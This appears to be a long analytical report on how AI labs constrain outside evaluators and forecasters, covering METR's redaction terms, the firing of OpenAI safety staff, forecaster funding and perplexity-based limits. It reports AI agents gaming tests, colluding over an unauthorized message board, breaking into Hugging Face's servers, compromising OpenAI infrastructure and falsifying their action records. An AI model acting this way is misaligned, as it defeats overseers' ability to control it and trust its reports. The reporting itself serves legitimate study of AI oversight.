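METR had no formal arrangement with OpenAI or Anthropic for its early tests. The labs supplied access and credits, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains, but had made no commitment to continue the access. Labs' rights over the text became clearer later, mainly because METR began to disclose them.

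In a note on independence in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the cuts, which were some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context about an interim report, and details of an "assurance checklist." He said that none of them changed the report's conclusions or tone.

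In the checklist, OpenAI answered METR's questions about how it built and tested the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says these answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Some of the answers were removed, so readers had to accept a reassuring conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. The removals may have been reasonable, since the answers probably described trade secrets, but outsiders would struggle to find an error in the removed answers.

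METR disclosed the same approval rule in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and again in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) added that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidential material, not for conclusions about safety, and that METR had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

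OpenAI did approve some unflattering findings. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's main measurement is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

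Both the labs and METR itself limit what METR's researchers can discuss. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. This makes a leak less likely, but it also prevents most colleagues from questioning the test while it is under way. RAND's nuclear physicists worked in similar isolation in the 1950s.

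In early 2026 METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without permission and avoid being shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could remove or anonymize its own non-public information, and could withdraw without anyone being told. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

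The four participants are the companies that stayed to the end. Because a company could withdraw silently, readers can't know whether a fifth joined and then left when it saw what METR was finding.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during a hacking test called ExploitGym, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR sent two staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who was working for METR on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26.

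They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Few companies would choose to publish findings like these about their own systems, so these results are good evidence that METR can report bad news.

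However, OpenAI set the scope. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and METR answered seven agreed questions. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether the company was planning adequate fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. After OpenAI's comments, METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, whereas in June it had made no changes to tone.

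METR stood by its conclusions and was unusually frank about the pressure it faced. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that its team knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. These considerations affected its judgment calls as it drafted and redacted the report.

OpenAI paid no fee for the work, but METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits because it had to rely on AI to read most of the records. That is a lot for a three-person investigation lasting about a month. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and tended to describe the agents' behavior too charitably, as readers pointed out in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report. They also noted that METR could not query the internal model behind most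 of the activity, which OpenAI had made unavailable to its own researchers too. One commenter praised the investigators but argued that a report should not be called independent if its subject can cut parts of it.

OpenAI described the arrangement more generously, telling readers of its technical report that METR and Redwood would publish "an independent report." METR had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

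### Three dismissals

About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

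The three published a letter on October 8. They denied leaking to the press or any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. Korbak said OpenAI had cited, orally but not in writing, the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Wang was told the problem was access to an executive's email, which Wang said the company had granted for recruiting and then failed to remove when asked. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

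OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on information, and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. The next day it said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not describe the violations.

Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had used disappearing messages on the private messaging app Signal to chat with Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's inquiry. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

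Both accounts could be largely true. A company under investigation has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders, and self-deleting messages leave no record for the company or for anyone who later examines the audit. Someone could break a rule against such messages while trying to help the auditor. But OpenAI hasn't said what information it thinks was mishandled, so its remaining staff have to guess which conversations are safe. Whatever the company intended, some of them will probably tell METR less as a result, which would reduce the evaluator's access without any change to its contract.

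### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI kept working with METR. On November 16 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each assess some of its work from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this much.

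Apollo Research, a London organization that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published unusually specific terms for its work with OpenAI. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what it could conclude.

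Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. This protects OpenAI from rumor, but the employees most likely to know about a problem work for the company that has to confirm it, and they have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs.

Goodfire's role is closer to ordinary contract work. It sells tools for examining what happens inside a model, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who want to find faults during training. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A tester that a lab might buy has a reason to please the lab, even after refusing once.

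| Date | Work | What the company could do to the text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | FrontierMath | Keep its own involvement secret, but not block test results | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Review and approve | METR |
| May 2026 or earlier | Four-company pilot | Remove its own non-public information or leave silently | METR |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Review, approve, and block conclusions that relied on non-public information | METR |
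| August 2026 | Hugging Face inquiry | Remove any non-public information | METR |
| From November 2026 | Apollo's assessment | Ask for removals, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Mowshowitz |

The terms have generally improved for evaluators, but not steadily. METR agreed to looser terms for the four-company pilot and later accepted an approval rule for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two government institutes with new names

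Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test AI models. Taxpayers fund both, so neither has to earn fees from the labs, but both have relied mainly on voluntary agreements to get access to models before release. Politicians decide what the institutes study, and in 2025 both governments changed their institutes' focus.

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its plans covered dangerous capabilities, loss of control, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with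 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

The American institute changed more. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share safety test results with the government, and the AI Safety Institute began work inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, ending the requirement, Meyer reported. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The center kept working on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also had to assess foreign rivals' models and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies.

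That September the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. It found that they performed worse than American models, were easier for attackers to hijack, and repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often. The findings may all be correct, but the center treated political slant as worth testing when the models were Chinese, though the British institute had just been told not to focus on it. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, so the department also benefits from an evaluation that shows American products ahead. Similarly, the tobacco industry supported research on asbestos, which could produce correct findings that also served the industry.

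A government can also pay for evaluations that it doesn't run. The British institute is one of METR's donors, so a minister who wanted to narrow the field's attention further could use grants as well as the institute's own program.

### Which risks get tested

The best-funded evaluators mostly study disasters, especially models that escape control or help someone build a weapon or break into a network. These risks are serious, and they are the ones that the evaluators' main donors and both governments care about. The evaluators give less attention to other harms, such as unfair loan decisions, damage to users' mental health, and invasions of privacy. University researchers and journalists can study many of these harms using released models, so inside access matters less. They still need money, and the large AI safety donors and the two institutes provide relatively little for this work.

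Access also affects whose models get tested. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Companies took part in 12, of which nine covered OpenAI models and five covered Anthropic models (two covered both). The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download and test without the companies' permission. No report covers a Google or xAI model. A lab that cooperates with METR thus exposes itself to more public criticism than one that doesn't. A reader who counted embarrassing findings would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models were the worst.

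The lab can influence the questions within a test. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI would like to reach these conclusions. METR will set its own priorities, but OpenAI has selected the one training run it will assess. In the LSE survey, officials who set the questions also tended to get more favorable reports. Testing a stated claim is still good science, provided that the assessor can also report what the claim leaves out.

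### Is dependence on access like dependence on money?

METR is close to a test of this question because it accepts access from labs but no fees. Its own disclosures suggest that it still faces pressures like those on a consultant who hopes for a renewed contract. In the four-company pilot, it offered the silent exit partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, and it objected to removals only when they were fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

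Evaluators can find access harder to replace than money. If one foundation stops giving, METR can ask another, but only OpenAI can provide OpenAI's unreleased models. When either the Air Force or RAND's staff was displeased with the other, RAND could look for other clients with similar problems. METR can't turn to another client for the records of what OpenAI's agents did in July.

In other ways, depending on labs for access constrains METR less than depending on them for money would. If a lab stopped cooperating, METR could still pay its staff and test released models. S&P's grades rose after issuers began paying for them, but a generous evaluation from METR would not earn it a fee. METR is also more open about these pressures than any think tank in the *New York Times* investigation of corporate donors was. It can be open without putting its funding at risk, since its donors presumably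 want to know how far to trust its reports. So far, METR has published damaging findings about OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has influenced which events METR investigated and how much of the evidence readers could see.

An evaluator's bargaining power depends partly on whether the lab could replace it. The Air Force gave way to RAND in 1962 because it relied on RAND's advice. OpenAI signed up four assessors at once. Their specialties differ, but if any one of them left, OpenAI could still say that outsiders were checking its work.

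## Who pays for forecasts about AI, and which futures do they cover?

AI forecasters depend on the labs less than evaluators do, because they don't need access to an unreleased model to predict when AI will run a research team or how many jobs it will replace. But the labs hold much of the best evidence about how fast AI is improving, so even forecasters who take no money from them may rely on what the labs decide to release.

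### Donors, sponsors and employers

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, is funded entirely by donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists one 2025 grant of $1,535,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of $500,000. The money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects and planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so one of the project's main donors has invested in a lab whose progress the project forecasts.

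*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the project well known, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the labs keep racing and one in which they slow down.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI both get most of their money from Coefficient Giving. The institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found after the Good Judgment Project, asks specialists and proven forecasters for probabilities, often on threats to human survival. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, and its *Capabilities Index* explains how to extend the trend in these scores to make a "naive forecast" of future models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

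Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gets money from both grants and paying clients. A company that sponsors a public tournament there chooses the subject, but everyone can see the questions and answers. A client that orders private forecasts can keep both to itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have economists and teams that track how much AI speeds up research. Like Shell's planners, these staff are funded by the company they work for. They also study that company's products, so the lab pays for the work, uses it and is assessed by it.

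| Forecaster | Who pays | Futures covered | Time horizon | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Donors | AI that replaces researchers and other experts, loss of control | Mostly one to three years | Forecasting model and assumptions |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Extinction, epidemics and other disasters | Up to 2100 | Questions, methods and pooled answers |
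| Epoch AI | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Capabilities | Extends current trends | Scores for each model |
| Metaculus | Grants and paying clients | Whatever users and sponsors ask | Months to decades | Public questions, but not private ones |
| Labs' research-progress teams | The lab | AI's share of AI research | The present, plus an OpenAI target for 2028 | Selected totals |
| OpenAI's economists | The lab | How people use AI at work | The recent past | Totals, but not the underlying records |

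Groups funded by donations make predictions, while the lab teams mostly describe the present. The labs may do this because they know their own records best, rather than out of caution. But the labs, which have the most data, offer little help to a reader who wants to know what will happen to jobs in 2032.

### Two reports eight days apart

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project and OpenAI each published a report on AI that does AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo,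 who expected it soonest, gave even odds of it happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The main reason for the change was a report by METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, for a speedup of about 1.7 times, which matches the forecasters' figure. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

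The forecasters then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of their own model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste," or judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on software research, relative to capability scores | July or December 2027 |
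| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods share evidence. The first uses METR's study of Anthropic and the fourth uses Anthropic's own figures, so a mistake about that one company could move several dates. The first method gives a later date if AI's contribution to the pace was only 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth since then.

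Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR kept control of its main conclusions and could disclose which of them depended on the missing material, which makes the assessment much better than a lab's unsupported assertion. Still, donors with no say over Anthropic paid for the AI Futures Project's forecast, and Anthropic decided how much of its own evidence the public could see.

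Anthropic also described its speedup differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was probably accurate, but it left out uncertainty that matters for forecasting the next year.

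On November 18 OpenAI published the second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures work inside the company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the main numbers. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing code to run models.

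OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, which could by itself have raised the agents' success rate considerably. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 10% to 65% would raise the overall success rate from 24% to 46%. OpenAI's models did improve during those months, but outsiders can't separate the two effects without the task records.

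OpenAI had explained its methods in more detail in September, in a report with the same main title. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also said there that it was making strong progress toward its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then, but OpenAI's would work under human supervision, so the two milestones may not be the same.

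OpenAI said that it was publishing these figures because the public needs to understand how AI is driving research, and that it would balance openness against security and trade secrets. It also released some unflattering data, including the effect of halting some training after the Hugging Face break-in. But it reported little about what the acceleration would lead to. The AI Futures Project went much further and called for an industry-wide pause. Readers can change the assumptions in its public model and see how the dates change, but they have to take OpenAI's 46% figure as given.

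### What OpenAI's economists could publish

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and moved the team's economic research group elsewhere in the company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people can.

In December 2025 *Wired*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two economic researchers had left. One was Tom Cunningham, who then joined METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes a farewell message in which Cunningham described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

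OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist, that it had expanded the team's scope to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, and that its economists still published rigorous analysis, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

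Kwon's position is reasonable for a company that makes the product, but it changes the economists' job. An economist who can estimate how many clerks will lose their jobs but has no remedy to offer may find the estimate harder to publish. OpenAI also had a great deal of money at stake. Futurism's *Closed Book* points to deals potentially worth hundreds of billions of dollars and argues that findings about lost jobs could weaken public confidence in AI.

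The public accounts don't identify a finished study that OpenAI blocked, and most of the people who spoke to *Wired* were anonymous. But OpenAI's reply was about staff and scope, and new hires don't show that the company released its unwelcome results. As with the twenty commissioned studies, a list of the projects the team had started would be better evidence than the papers it published. ExxonMobil's climate projections showed that good research inside a company is weak evidence of what the public will hear.

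OpenAI's economists have continued to publish research on work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating tasks to AI agents. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many.

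These figures show how much people use the tool, but tokens are a poor measure of legal work, and the records can't show whether someone lost a job because a colleague used Codex. The paper discusses what the changes might mean for how companies organize their staff. It also discloses that two of its academic coauthors were paid contractors for OpenAI. It lists its reviewers, including Sarah Friar, who joined OpenAI as chief financial officer in 2024, but doesn't report whether any of them objected to anything in it.

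Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series on how people use its models at work. That May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. So labs don't always avoid discussing AI's effect on jobs. But a warning like this also advertises how capable the product is, and an executive's prediction gives outsiders much less to examine than a study with data.

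### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, before a model learns to answer questions, its developers train it to predict the next word in huge amounts of writing (more precisely the next token, which may be part of a word). The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

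Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another. The loss is (ln 2 + ln 8)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, where lower is better for both. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than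 Anthropic had.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses too, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan's examples, given in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), are OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

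The second drawback is that labs could cheat, with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that labs could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

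Ivanov tested part of this argument in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure that those models would, especially if the labs had no other way to improve them.

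OpenAI's data offers some support for the third drawback. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of models, for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for Astra in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. OpenAI concluded that researchers tend to find other uses for computing power when new rules restrict one use.

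The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements, and Kaplan wants to keep it and also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice, since any limit will hold back some labs' methods more than others. It isn't clear from the published figures which of the two a limit on loss would favor.

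The choice of measure still matters because regulators and journalists will watch whatever number the labs report. If they watch perplexity, they may overlook gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers more, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions and how the company divides its computing power. The two companies set out to measure danger responsibly and understandably started with what they can count, but all of these measures describe what happens inside a lab. They would not show whether a customer used the model to commit fraud or whether a call center had dismissed its staff.

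### Do donors favor short timelines and disasters?

Critics complained that Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND favored research on catastrophic risks. The same complaint can apply to AI forecasters, many of whom depend on a few donors who are also concerned about these risks.

Donors state many of their subject preferences themselves. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will support forecasting as well as AI safety and governance, but expects only "a small minority" of its grants to go to topics unrelated to global catastrophes. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* states that most of its grants aim to reduce catastrophic risks. This is a legitimate choice, but a forecaster who wants to study AI's effect on rents or retirement would probably have to look elsewhere for funding.

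The claim that donors push forecasters toward early dates is weaker. Kokotajlo published a detailed AI forecast in 2021, years before the project received Tallinn's grant, so the grant seems to have supported views he already held, as in the case of the shipbuilder and the carrier analyst. The project's dates have also moved both ways, including a delay that a donor who wanted early dates would not have welcomed. In *AI 2027*, AI automates all coding by 2027, but by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved it to mid-2028.

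The forecasters mainly answer that they aim for accuracy and let others check their work. They promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier method, which used the length of coding tasks AI could complete, had "huge weaknesses," and they added other methods. Few organizations grade themselves this openly, and readers will soon be able to check the latest forecast too.

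The Forecasting Research Institute's results also count against the idea that donors' funding leads to alarming forecasts. In its 2022 tournament, the median estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with proven records. The institute reported both, although a funder worried about extinction might have preferred the higher one. The forecasters who gave the lower estimate also underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics in the next few years, so their estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

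People with very different sources of funding have also given early dates for AGI. When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They benefit when investors are excited about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that the dates were right, but it shows that early dates don't depend on philanthropic funding.

The criticism is therefore more convincing about which questions forecasters ask than about their answers. It also applies to how forecasts lead to recommendations. *AI 2027* states that its scenario is not a recommendation, but its November update calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow AI development. Someone who believes the forecast could reasonably reach that conclusion. But the project now campaigns for a policy that its forecasts support, so readers should be as careful about its choice of subjects as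 they would be with any think tank that has a cause.

### Futures without an obvious client

Investors will pay to learn which jobs AI can do, because the answer affects profits. It is harder to find a client for a study of what laid-off office workers in a small city will be doing in 2035. The workers don't yet know they will lose their jobs, and the city may not set aside money for forecasts until its tax revenue falls. Governments and universities study employment, but rarely with access to AI labs' records.

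In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee ends up controlling the most capable AI. The companies and governments best able to pay for more research on this kind of concentration of power are also the ones likely to be on such a committee. Donors could fund the research instead, and the Transformative AI Fund lists governance after the arrival of AGI among its main subjects. The future of countries without a leading lab and ordinary life with AI after the 2030s also seem to get little attention. These are impressions that someone could test.

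A researcher could test whether funders affect which futures AI forecasts cover by collecting every public AI forecast from one year, recording who paid for each, and sorting them by subject and time horizon. The Institute for the Future's report list allows a similar study of the 1970s. Metaculus would be a useful comparison, because people can propose questions there without pay. If unpaid users often ask about jobs or inequality and sponsors rarely do, money is probably shaping the agenda. If neither group asks about them, the reason may be what interests forecasters.

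Published forecasts don't show which studies were proposed but never funded. Grantmakers could release anonymous summaries of rejected applications, which would show whether anyone had proposed studying the neglected futures. AI labs could list the subjects their economists have started to study, without releasing the results. Some subjects may be neglected for good reasons, such as a lack of data. A researcher could ask a panel of people who don't depend on AI money, including labor economists and local officials, to rank the questions they most want answered, then compare that list with the questions that funded studies address.

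## Which funding and publication rules protect an evaluator from the company it evaluates?

An AI lab can influence an outside evaluation by choosing the evaluator, paying it, deciding what it can see, editing its report or deciding whether to invite it back. Most safeguards address only one or two of these. METR, for instance, takes no fees from labs, but OpenAI could still have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

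### Who gives the money

Core funding prevents a funder from setting the research question, so researchers can change it, as Wohlstetter's team at RAND did in the bomber study. The funder still decides on the next grant, so one five-year grant protects an evaluator better than five one-year grants. The Air Force also gave RAND secret information, whereas a foundation can give an AI evaluator only money, so the evaluator still has to ask the lab for access to the model.

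A cap on each funder's share of the budget makes losing any one funder less dangerous. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year and has $5 million in reserve. If a funder that supplies 25% of the budget leaves, the reserve covers the gap for two years. If the funder supplied 96%, which is Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's listed donations, the reserve would last about six months. The cap should also count free computing and model credits, which METR relies on. A cap does little if the funders all want the same thing. RAND's experience also suggests that many small project contracts bring more paperwork and more clients who might take offense, so a cap works best when the funders give general support.

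Labs could also pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund, initially funded through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI labs. It argues that donations have been too small and unpredictable to support the field. With a common fund, a lab pays the same whether its report is favorable or unfavorable, which removes the reward that S&P could earn by raising a grade.

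Pooling the labs' money doesn't remove the interests they share. None of them gains much from a study of unfair loan decisions or lost jobs, so a fund they govern could pay for honest tests, but only on a narrow set of subjects. The labs could supply the money and let other people choose the subjects. A lab can also quit a voluntary fund after a bad report, so a compulsory fee would protect evaluators better.

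### Who chooses the evaluator

If a third party assigns evaluators, a lab can't choose a lenient one. Commercial auditors worry about clients making that choice. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that careful firms need rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting them. That had happened in Gujarat, where plants paid much less than a proper audit cost. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both writers' firms sell such audits, so they would gain from rules that create demand for them, but the Gujarat figures suggest they are right about undercutting.

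Assignment isn't enough to protect an evaluator who then works for the lab. Murrie and Boccaccini's forensic experts were randomly assigned, but they still leaned toward the side they thought they were working for. In Gujarat, assignment was only one of several changes.

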